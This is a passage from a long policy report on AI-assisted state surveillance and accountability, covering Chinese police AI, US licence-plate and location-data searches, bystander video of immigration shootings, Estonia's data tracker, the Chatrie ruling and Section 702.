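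China's system in Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, is much harsher. It combines medical, location, communications and utility data on the Uyghur minority, and some of the connected cameras use software meant to recognise Uyghur faces. Yet investigators found that detentions were based on simple rules, not AI predictions. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which relies mostly on sources examined in mid-2025, reports that the platform was still expanding.

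Newer evidence from China is more about attempts to build surveillance tools than about their use. The accounts that OpenAI banned in February 2025 show that someone was working on software to find demonstrations, but they don't show whether the Chinese police used it or arrested anyone as a result.

In the United States, the best records are the search logs of Flock's licence-plate network. EFF found that more than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests between December 2024 and October 2025. Officers typed in the reasons for the searches, so there is little doubt that they took place. Some may have been part of legitimate investigations into violence or threats, and the logs do not show whether any discouraged people from protesting. The true number of protest-related searches is unknown because officers often give vague reasons.

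Other claims about the United States are still allegations. In October 2025, EFF and other groups sued the federal government on behalf of three trade unions, alleging that it was using AI to search the social media posts of visa holders and other lawful residents for opinions it disliked. Schneier and Cohn make the general claim that immigration agents use mass surveillance against protesters, but they do not measure its effect. The AI tax agency described earlier, which investigates a president's enemies, is hypothetical.

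### From local control to lasting rule

Beraja and colleagues compare prefectures within China, whose central government was never close to falling during the years they studied. Their results can show that police AI made local unrest less likely in weather that favours protest, but not that the government would have been in danger without it. They do not think the country's stability rests mainly on AI so far. Concluding from fewer local protests that a regime will last longer requires assuming that the prevented protests would have grown into a threat to the leadership. Most local protests do not, and some may even help a government by alerting it to problems it can fix.

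The technology may also become more effective than it was in these studies. The Chinese data end in 2020, and facial recognition can identify people in a crowd but does not reveal what they say in private. Language models can read messages, so Amodei's warning that AI could find opponents before they organise is plausible. However, nobody has measured how well such a system suppresses dissent.

*AI-tocracy* provides evidence that repression can help fund better tools. Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, facial recognition companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, the purchases improve the technology, and the technology strengthens the government. They provide evidence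 for each step but don't show that the cycle can continue indefinitely.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that AI cannot make the large-scale predictions that its admirers and critics expect. Officials have to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. If they set the threshold too high, they miss real opponents, but if they set it too low, they harass loyal citizens and create new grievances. The essay says that China swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. It also describes the all-seeing state as partly a "panopticon bluff", which works because people overestimate what the software can do.

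This is a good objection to the idea of perfect control, but a ruler does not need perfect control. The Chinese studies found that even fairly crude tools had effects, and the authorities in Xinjiang used their platform to detain people on arbitrary grounds. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, but could not eliminate them while people had reason to hide their views.

The claim that AI could make a tyranny permanent goes furthest beyond the evidence. Between them, the Chinese studies cover 1994 to 2020, when the country had no change of regime. They also contain little about the quarrels and changes of mind among leaders that Caplan thinks brought down earlier dictatorships. Researchers could test the claim directly only by comparing how long governments with and without AI surveillance survive, which would take decades. If the claim is true, some people would by then be living under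 a government they could not remove.

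## Can citizens watch the powerful in practice?

Brin expects that if citizens can see what officials do, officials will behave better because someone may be watching, and someone will be able to punish those who misbehave anyway. Body cameras, bystanders' phones, requests for police logs and Estonia's record of who has looked at whose data have each tested at least one of these expectations.

### Body cameras

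Police forces began buying body cameras in large numbers after an experiment in Rialto, California, in 2012. Officers there used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras as on shifts with them. For years this was the most commonly cited study of body cameras, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, but Rialto had only 54 front-line officers.

Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes how 2,224 officers were randomly assigned to wear a camera or go without one. The Lab @ DC, a research team in the city government, designed the trial with the police department. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on officers' use of force, the complaints against them and the outcomes of their cases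 in court.

The trial may understate what cameras can do. Officers often answer calls together, so an officer without a camera could be standing next to one with a camera. Washington's police had also tightened their rules on force years earlier under an agreement with the Justice Department, which probably left less misconduct to prevent.

Later reviews found some benefits elsewhere. In 2020 a review of 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, found that cameras can reduce complaints but have no consistent effect on force. A 2021 review by Morgan Williams and colleagues, which included newer and larger studies, estimated that complaints fell by about 17 per cent and use of force by nearly 10 per cent. A fall in complaints is hard to interpret, because people may drop false complaints when they learn there is a recording, or true ones because they do not expect it to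 help.

The Campbell review also suggested that cameras may reduce force more where officers have less freedom to switch them off. Control matters because a body camera points at the citizen and the officer's department keeps the recording. If the department can also decide whether anyone else sees it, the camera adds to police surveillance of the public with little benefit to the public.

### Five shootings on video

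Bystanders who film with their own phones do not have this problem. They have filmed many of the immigration raids carried out by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GBH's *Minnesota shooting of Venezuelan man is the latest* (2026) describes five shootings in which video contradicted what officials first said, though not all the video came from bystanders.

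| Person shot | Officials' first account | What the video showed |
|---|---|---|
| Silverio Villegas González, killed near Chicago, September 2025 | He dragged an agent with his car and seriously injured him | On local police body cameras, the agent walked around and called his injuries "nothing major" |
| Marimar Martinez, wounded in Chicago, October 2025 | She chased a Border Patrol vehicle and drove at an officer | According to her lawyers, the agent steered into her truck |
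| Renee Good, killed in Minneapolis, 7 January 2026 | She rammed officers in an "act of domestic terrorism" | She told an officer "I'm not mad at you" shortly before the shooting; it is unclear whether her car touched the agent who fired |
| Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis, wounded in Minneapolis, 14 January 2026 | He and others ambushed an officer, who fired in self-defence | Nothing that supported the officer's story of a beating with a broom and a shovel |
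| Alex Pretti, killed in Minneapolis, 24 January 2026 | He approached officers with a handgun and violently resisted | He was holding his phone and never brandished the gun, which he had a permit to carry |

The videos quickly let the public check official accounts. By the day after Pretti's death, WUTC's *Videos refute DHS account of fatal shooting in Minneapolis* (2026) had reported that he was filming when officers pepper-sprayed him and that one of them had taken his gun. *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) reached similar conclusions but cautioned that the investigation had barely begun. At a hearing in February, Republican senator Rand Paul made the officials in charge of deportations watch a video of the shooting. Courts dismissed the criminal charges against Martinez, Sosa-Celis and Sosa-Celis's housemate.

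But the cameras did not prevent the shootings. Several people were filming when an agent killed Pretti, who had his own phone in his hand. Brin's imaginary officer follows the rules because she knows strangers are watching, but these agents fired in front of witnesses with cameras. They may have expected no punishment or had no time to think about the cameras. The footage was much more useful as evidence than as a deterrent.

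### From footage to punishment

Footage helps less when the agency under suspicion holds it. Federal authorities had video of the Sosa-Celis shooting "within hours", according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026). They still took 30 days to drop the charges against Sosa-Celis, and the public did not see the video until April.

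State prosecutors also had to wait for evidence. Minnesota sued DHS in March for refusing to hand over evidence from all three Minneapolis shootings, according to JURIST's *Minnesota county prosecutor files charges against ICE agent in shooting incident* (2026). Federal authorities did not release the body-camera footage, witness statements and Good's car until July, MPR News (2026) reported. Villegas González's case went differently because the local police, who had not fired the shots, held the revealing footage. This supports Brin's view that rival institutions can expose one another.

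The Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026), which prosecutes crimes in Minneapolis, brought charges in May without waiting for the federal evidence. It charged Christian Castro, the ICE officer accused of shooting Sosa-Celis, with assault and falsely reporting a crime. ICE's director had acknowledged that Castro was one of two agents who lied about the incident.

The governor of Texas, where Castro was in jail, would not immediately sign a warrant to extradite him to Minnesota, and a federal judge refused to order the transfer. The jail released him in August. A week later, federal prosecutors charged him with lying to investigators, according to the Associated Press' *ICE officer charged with lying to investigators* (2026).

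Accounts conflict over whether the ICE agent will face a federal charge for the shooting itself. MPR News' *Feds decline to charge ICE agent in Minneapolis shooting* (2026) reported that prosecutors had decided against a civil rights charge. A source told the Associated Press that the civil rights inquiry was still open, and that the prosecutor who had pushed for the charge had lost his job and was under investigation.

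By September, prosecutors had not decided whether to bring charges over the killings of Good and Pretti. Sledge (2026), in *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti’s Killers Looms Over Minneapolis*, reported that the choice would probably fall to whoever won November's election for county attorney. One candidate's yard signs read "PROSECUTE ICE". Edwards and Wild (2026), in *Alex Pretti’s family say they have no answers*, reported that in late October Pretti's parents were accusing the Justice Department of violating their rights under a federal law for crime victims. Clear video from several angles had discredited the official account of Pretti's killing within a day, but nine months later no one had been brought to trial for it.

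### What happened to the people filming

Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, said in July 2025 that videotaping agents during operations was "violence". Agents have since filmed people who were recording them.

NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) describes how Michael Khalili spent months driving behind ICE vehicles in Minneapolis and recording what officers did. He says officers photographed him and his car and told him to stop. The day after one encounter in March, the government revoked his membership of Global Entry, a programme that speeds travellers through border checks. It restored his membership when a journalist asked about it. In June prosecutors charged 15 Minnesota activists with conspiring to impede or injure an officer, and one of the counts involved following ICE vehicles. Khalili stopped observing because his wife feared agents would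 arrest him in front of their children.

Court papers from Maine, *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), describe more direct intimidation. An agent phoned an observer, Carlyn Williams, and warned that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. He also entered her in an investigative database, and border officers later detained her and her spouse because of the entry. Other agents drove to observers' homes while the observers followed them, to show that ICE knew where they lived. The command centre replied "Take em home" when one team reported doing this.

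The government had told the court in Maine that any threats came from a few officers acting on their own. But a witness testifying for the department later said that agents were allowed to lead observers home, and that threatening them with a terrorist label could be an appropriate technique. The observers' lawyers chose these excerpts to support the injunction motion they filed in October, before any ruling on it. Still, sworn testimony from the department's own witness is better evidence of a practice than complaints from people who dislike ICE.

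A July lawsuit in California also accuses agents of using facial recognition on observers, according to Kansas Press Association's *Lawsuit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026). ABC7 Chicago's *Chicagoan confronted by agents for filming immigration arrest* (2026) reports that an agent allegedly pointed a long gun at a woman who was filming. Civil liberties lawyers have had to sue for documents to find out what instructions agents have about people with cameras, according to Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*.

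DHS told NPR that ICE respects people's right to observe but will act if they obstruct its operations. Some observers may have committed obstruction, which is a crime. But that would not explain why the government took away Khalili's travel privileges and then gave them back when a reporter called.

These encounters closely resemble Schneier's example of the officer and the citizen who learn each other's names. The agent gets the observer's face and number plate, and from them a name, an address and a travel record, while the observer gets a video of someone who may be wearing a mask. Khalili, Williams and her spouse have all stopped observing, so fewer people now watch the agents.

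### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia lets citizens watch officials without going anywhere near them. Its data tracker shows people who has looked at their government records. Each query goes through several steps:

1. An official, or an automatic system, requests a person's record from a public database.
2. The database's software notes the request in a standard format.
3. The person logs in to the state website, eesti.ee, and opens the tracker. It collects the notes over X-Road, the network that connects Estonia's public databases, and displays them together.
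4. A person who finds an entry they cannot explain can ask the institution about it or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate, which can impose fines.

The Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute in Cambridge, points out that citizens can use such a service without knowing how their government is organised. According to Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, the tracker shows who opened a record, when and for what purpose. However, *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu research proposal, suggests that people may be unable to see which details someone looked at, whether an employee or a computer made the query, or the reason for it.

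The tracker also doesn't show every query. Each database owner has to build its own connection to it, as the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains, so an empty page may only mean that a database is not connected. Some queries are also exempt. The tracker is one way of meeting the right of access in European data protection law, and states may restrict that right to protect national security or a criminal investigation. Citizens may therefore be unable to see queries by detectives and intelligence officers, who have the most power to harm them.

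The tracker has still exposed a problem. Some people who had not had an appointment for some time found that doctors had apparently opened their records. The cause was software that made queries automatically, without a legal basis. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that hundreds of companies and institutions had this kind of access. A person who passed on data in the same way would face a fine of €1,200, and a company €32,000. The tracker was not designed to find faulty software, but patients could notice the queries because they knew better than an auditor when they had last seen a doctor.

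The tracker's effect on snooping is harder to judge, because the Information System Authority's description gives no figures for how many people use it or how many officials it has caught. The country has also had a scandal over officials' unauthorised access to bank accounts. The Ministry of Justice promised an audit and three parliamentary committees planned a joint meeting, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. Citizens may notice a strange entry in their own records, but only an auditor or a parliament can find out whether thousands of other people have similar entries.

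### Mapping the licence-plate cameras

American drivers have no such tracker, so volunteers add the Flock cameras they spot to DeFlock, a public online map. In early 2025 Flock sent DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, a legal demand over the map's name, but the map stayed up. It shows where the cameras are but not how the police use them. To learn that, people need the search logs, which they can often get through public-records requests.

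Public-records requests helped to end a contract in Evanston, a suburb of Chicago. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published search logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through such a request. The logs showed that local officers around the country were running searches on behalf of immigration agents. Soon afterwards the site reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras in several states, including Illinois, for a woman who had had an abortion.

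Illinois law forbids sharing plate data for either purpose. The Illinois secretary of state ordered an audit, which found in August that Flock had given federal border officials access to cameras in the state. Evanston then switched off its cameras and moved to end its contract with Flock.

Opponents in Denver were less successful. The city council unanimously rejected an extension of Flock's contract in May 2025, but the mayor later extended it without the council's approval. Cancelling a contract also protects drivers only within the city limits. Someone who lives in Evanston and works in the next town may still pass a camera every morning, and police elsewhere can search for their car.

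### What the successful cases had in common

In Evanston, the researchers could get the logs at little risk to themselves, and an official had the power to order an audit. In Minneapolis, people had excellent footage, but agents could identify and frighten those who filmed. The county could charge an officer, but it could not make Texas hand him over or federal agencies share their evidence promptly. Estonia makes it easy and safe for citizens to watch officials, but does not show them some of the most important queries.

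Failure to meet any one of these conditions seems to be enough to protect the officials. When people have access but no protection, too few are willing to look. When they have both but no institution can punish wrongdoing, what they find may embarrass an agency without changing what it does. The institution also needs to be independent of the people it judges, and Castro's case shows how much a federal government can slow a local prosecutor.

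The evidence is biased toward cases that reporters and lawyers thought worth pursuing. Shootings that no one filmed tend to go unreported, and videos that confirm an official account attract little attention. The cases are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when citizens watch the powerful than of how often this works.

### AI on both sides

So far, AI has probably helped governments more than the citizens trying to watch them. Facial recognition needs named photographs of faces. The government has passport and visa photographs, while a citizen trying to identify a government agent has only what is on the internet, and many agents cover their faces.

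Some activists have tried to identify agents anyway. Politico reported in August 2025 that Dominick Skinner, who runs a website naming ICE staff, was using AI to fill in the hidden parts of masked agents' faces and then searching the web for matches. He said his group had named at least 20 people this way. The software has to invent whatever the mask covers, so it can easily produce someone else's face. After Renee Good's death, people shared AI "unmasked" pictures of the agent who shot her, and some accused an uninvolved man. ICE can also misidentify people, but it has more records to check a match against.

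AI is safer to use for sorting documents, such as Flock's logs of millions of searches, because an error doesn't necessarily put a stranger in danger. But phone cameras and public-records laws, which both existed long before chatbots, produced most of the successes described here.

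## Do laws restrain the agencies that hold the data?

Citizens who catch an agency watching people improperly need a law that forbids it and an institution willing to enforce that law. In the United States, the most important such law is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only after finding a fair probability that the search will produce such evidence, and the warrant must describe what the police may search.

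None of this applies unless what the police do counts as a "search". Until 1967 the courts mainly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. That year, in *Katz v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that recording a man's calls from a public telephone booth was a search even though no officer had entered the booth. Since then, any government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable has counted as a search.

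### Records held by someone else

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, now called the third-party doctrine, to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. The doctrine covered a fairly small part of most people's lives in 1979, but companies now also hold their customers' messages, photographs and location records.

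The Court made a large exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. By five votes to four, the justices held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The majority reasoned that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people had never expected the police to know everywhere they went. In effect, the Court treated the labour that tracking once required as part of the privacy Americans already had, and refused to let new technology remove that protection.

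### Nineteen phones near a bank

The Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone. More than three weeks later the police still had no suspect, and they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to say which phones were inside a boundary drawn on a map. The boundary was a circle with a radius of 150 metres, covering about seven hectares, including a church.

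Google could answer because more than 500 million people had switched on Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres at best. It disclosed the data in three steps:

1. Google listed the phones inside the circle from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it, without names. There were 19.
2. The police chose nine, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, including movements outside the circle.
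3. The police chose three, and Google named their users. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

Six justices held that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as one. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally fits easily into two hours, and that police could pick those places and times. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If six hours of data didn't count as a search, it would be unclear whether an officer could request the morning's data and then, half an hour later, the afternoon's. Kagan wrote that a government that can look up any few hours of anyone's past has "a virtual panopticon", even if it looks at only a little each time.

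The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to agree to something, so the government's rule could have exposed their emails and calendars too.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would drop the test based on expectations of privacy. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking is a search when an officer could follow someone for just as long without a warrant. Kagan's best answer is that an officer can follow only one person, chosen in advance, while Location History covered everyone and showed where they had already been. Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, since Chatrie could edit, export or delete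 it.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips. He wrote that until at least the late 19th century, a grand jury could have demanded such a record without anyone calling it a search. He thinks legislatures should take the lead in regulating new technology.

### What the justices left open

The Court did not decide whether the Midlothian warrant was valid. Chatrie argued that Google had to search all 500 million accounts to find 19 phones, which he compared to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain contraband. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that if the courts agree, the police would probably also have to give up tower dumps, such as those that caught the High Country Bandits, and searches for everyone who has looked up a particular poison. One federal appeals court has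 already ruled that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. The day after *Chatrie*, the justices told two other courts to reconsider their geofence rulings, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the police decided for themselves whose data to examine more closely. They first asked for more data on all 19 phones and shortened the list only because Google insisted, so the company restrained them more than the warrant did. Even among the nine phones they settled on, data from three had led to homes, a school or a hospital.

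Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This one company's decision ended most use of the technique a year before the Supreme Court ruled on it. The ruling still matters for other companies that keep similar records, and for whatever replaces them.

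### Buying the data instead

The Fourth Amendment limits what the government can compel a company to hand over. It is much less clear that the amendment limits what the government can buy, and *Chatrie* did not address the question. Gorsuch's property theory might not restrict such purchases either, because he relied on Google's promise to protect Chatrie's data from unauthorised disclosure, and the terms of many apps permit sharing.

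Federal statutes leave a similar gap. A 1986 law forbids phone and internet companies to give customers' records to the government without legal process, but it generally lets them share those records with private parties, and it does not cover most data brokers. A phone's location can therefore pass from an app to an advertising network, then to a broker, and then to the police.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) bought location data this way through a product called Webloc. The ATF ran 341 searches, according to *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Of these, 222 were tied to case numbers, 64 related to violent crime and 55 were for training and demonstrations. In one case, investigators looked for phones near a defence contractor's offices at the time of an arson attack. The prosecutor and the judge were uncomfortable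 with the purchased data, so the ATF got a court order for phone-mast records instead.

Worry about what a judge would think therefore had some effect, but only because the arson investigation was heading for court. An immigration officer using the same tool to find someone to deport, or an analyst writing an intelligence report, may never have to tell a judge where the information came from. Cox obtained an internal document showing that the Border Patrol's parent agency had used advertising data to track phones (*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, 2026).

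The ATF cancelled its contract in June 2026, six days after aides to Wyden, a Democrat, and Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman, met its director. The aides had pointed out that four states ban the sale of such data, and that the Federal Trade Commission had treated its sale to government agencies as an unfair practice. But federal law does not prevent the next director from signing a new contract.

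The FBI has given shifting answers about whether it buys Americans' location data, and the public still does not know whether it does. In 2023 its director told Wyden that, to his knowledge, the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising, as Gizmodo recounts. In March 2026 his successor was asked to promise not to buy Americans' location data. He replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and buys commercially available information. The bureau then noted that his answer had not mentioned location data, according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*.

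Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the purchases. "The key words are commercially available," he said, as TechSpot reports. The FBI, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, though it does seem odd to forbid it to buy data that advertisers and foreign spies can buy. But that inconsistency is at least as good a reason to ban the sale to everyone as to let the police buy the data. An official report made public in 2023 acknowledged that such data "can reveal sensitive and intimate information", as CBS News reported.

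The House of Representatives passed a ban on these purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not. In September 2026 the intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data, with statistics on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that federal police agencies publish nothing comparable, although they are the ones that can arrest people.

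### How the telephone programme ended

The collection of Americans' telephone records shows how far officials can stretch a law when outsiders cannot read their interpretation. They relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, a case about one robbery suspect's telephone line, to argue that nobody had a constitutional interest in dialled numbers. They also persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, that everyone's call records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. That court approved the programme in May 2006 but wrote no opinion explaining why until August 2013, after Snowden's leak. The leak included an order to Verizon, so the ACLU, a Verizon customer, could prove that the programme affected it. In May 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's interpretation but did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.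 A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and made the NSA ask for those linked to particular numbers. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records collected under this smaller programme because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and it soon stopped using the power.

### How Section 702 works

Section 702 has been harder to limit, partly because Congress openly authorised it in 2008. Once a year the surveillance court reviews the rules for choosing targets, storing messages and searching them, along with "certifications" that set out the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect. Analysts then pick the targets without needing the court's approval for each one, and send the targets' email addresses or phone numbers to American companies, which must hand over the messages.

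The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, or anyone in the United States, but a target's messages include those to and from Americans. If an engineer in Chicago emails a supplier in Istanbul who is a target, the NSA receives the engineer's email. This is called incidental collection, although it is a predictable result of how the surveillance is designed. The agencies have never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages they hold.

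The FBI gets part of this material and can search it for an American by name, phone number or email address. It needs no warrant, on the theory that the government already collected the messages lawfully. Critics call this a backdoor search, because an agent can read an American's messages without showing a judge the evidence that a wiretap on the same person would have required.

### The FBI's searches

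In 2023 the government released a surveillance court opinion showing that the FBI had broken its search rules more than 278,000 times, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. Agents had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the search on the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found only eight of the names had enough connection to foreign activity to justify searching for them.

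The people the FBI looked up came from both sides of American politics, so these searches do not show a campaign against one party. Many agents misunderstood the rules, and their software made mistakes easy by including Section 702 data in a search unless the agent excluded it.

In 2021 the FBI reversed that setting, so that agents had to choose to include the data, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for searches of 100 or more names at a time. Searches for Americans fell from 3.4 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The first drop overstates the effect, because about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims of a single foreign hacking campaign and the 2021 total counted some searches more than once. Even so, the new default and the approval requirement seem to have reduced searches more than years of training and reminders did.

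The count may also miss some searches. The Justice Department's inspector general has described a filter in one FBI system that let agents pull up particular people's messages without the system recording a search, so auditors had nothing to check.

Congress wrote the FBI's approval rules into law in 2024 and prohibited searches intended only to find evidence of ordinary crime. But it also widened the range of companies the government can force to help with the collection. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House, 212 to 212.

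### A lapse that stopped very little

The 2024 law extended Section 702 by only two years. After several short extensions, it lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's annual certification expires. The Brennan Center calculates that the certification will expire on 17 March 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

The expiry date made Congress debate the programme, but the certification removed most of the pressure to agree. Supporters of a warrant rule had hoped to use the deadline. Two days before the lapse, Guariglia (2026) argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress should let Section 702 expire if it would not add such a rule.

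In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangered Americans at home and troops abroad. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, are pushing for renewal before the members elected in November take their seats. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected that adding it at the last stage would avoid a proper debate and vote. As of 4 December, it was uncertain whether the final bill would include Section 702, with or without a warrant rule.

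A warrant rule would protect only Americans. The supplier in Istanbul would be no better protected than before, even if no one had ever suspected him of anything.

### Why courts have rarely stepped in

Someone who wants to challenge secret surveillance in an American court usually has to prove that it affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who regularly spoke to people abroad challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could only guess that the government had intercepted their calls. The government had assured the justices that it would notify anyone it prosecuted with evidence from the programme, and that those defendants could then challenge the surveillance. In fact, the Justice Department had not been notifying such defendants, and it began to do so only later that year.

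Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, was among those who eventually received notice, after he had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for his messages without a warrant. The ruling was the first of its kind and came about 13 years after his arrest. The judge still let the government use the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

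This "good-faith exception" also prevented Timothy Carpenter from benefiting from the ruling that bears his name, and Chatrie will probably lose for the same reason. Basaaly Moalin, whose case was the telephone programme's one claimed success, persuaded an appeals court in 2020 that the programme had been illegal, but the court upheld his conviction. It is reasonable not to free a bank robber just because the law changed after his arrest, but the exception also lets an agency use a new technique for years, stop only when a court rules against it, and keep the convictions.

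### Software that reads everything

Most of these rules assume that a person searches for something and then reads it. The statute defines a "query" of Section 702 data as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Americans' messages from storage. That definition worked fairly well when an agent had to type in a name, because auditors could count the searches and ask the reason for each.

Suppose instead that an analyst asks a language model to read all of the Istanbul supplier's messages and list the contacts who might help him obtain aircraft parts. The analyst doesn't type any American's name, but the model reads the Chicago engineer's emails and puts her first on the list. An agency could argue that nobody had searched for her. One such request could reveal as much as thousands of conventional searches, yet might not be counted in the published total.

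Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models weaken the rules meant to protect Americans. One of those rules requires analysts to hide Americans' names in many of the reports they circulate. This rule offers less protection when software can often identify someone from a description of their job, home town and opinions.

The same difficulty arises with purchased data, which is subject to fewer rules. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool it could use on Americans. The Pentagon's own policies would mostly govern the analysis, apart from any limits in the supplier's contract.

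Critics of such analysis can cite *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, because both rulings protect people against the police learning what they could not practically have learned in the past. But the rulings concerned how the police acquired the data, and neither held that analysing lawfully acquired data more thoroughly is a new search. The judge in Hasbajrami's case did treat a later search as a separate event that needed its own justification. If higher courts agree, they could apply the same reasoning to analysis by a model.

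Congress could also define a search by what the software produces. Any answer that revealed something about an identifiable American would then need a recorded reason, whatever the analyst had typed. This would close much of the gap, although the software would have to recognise the Americans in its answers and would sometimes get this wrong.

### Missing overseers

Rules inside secret agencies depend on people with security clearance to check that they are followed, and the United States now has fewer people doing this. PCLOB, the board that discredited the telephone programme, has lacked a quorum since President Trump dismissed some of its members in January 2025. Its one remaining member cannot open a formal investigation or adopt recommendations on the board's behalf. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in district court, but an appeals court let the dismissals stand.

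The government has cut back other watchdogs. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut almost all the staff of the office that investigated civil rights complaints against its agents. Two months later the FBI closed the internal auditing office it had set up in 2020 to monitor whether it was complying with surveillance law, and gave the work to another division. The published number of searches has stayed low since then, which is somewhat reassuring, but fewer independent people can check whether it is accurate.

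The surveillance court still reviews Section 702 every year, and the Justice Department still reports violations to it. But the court learns about most violations from the executive branch, so if the officials who look for them become less thorough, the judges will hear about fewer and the FBI's record will appear to improve.

### Bulk interception in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights lets people challenge a secret surveillance law that might affect them without proving that anyone read their messages, provided they have no effective remedy in their own country. Campaign groups and journalists relied on this rule after Snowden revealed that the British agency GCHQ was tapping internet cables. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber ruled that Britain had violated their rights to privacy and free expression.

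The court held that states may use bulk interception to look for unknown threats. It reasoned that the intrusion grows in stages as the agency intercepts and briefly stores the traffic, picks out some of it with search terms, lets analysts examine the results, and keeps or shares what they find, so each stage needs safeguards. The British system had three main faults. A minister approved the warrants instead of someone independent, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and officials could use terms linked to a particular person without special permission.

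By the time the court ruled, Britain had replaced the law. Under the new law, which Parliament passed in 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant before it takes effect, which is known as the double lock. This is an improvement, and pressure from the courts and from Snowden's revelations helped bring it about. But the judgment also allowed governments to keep collecting data in bulk if they followed the right procedures, which was a defeat for people who want bulk collection banned.

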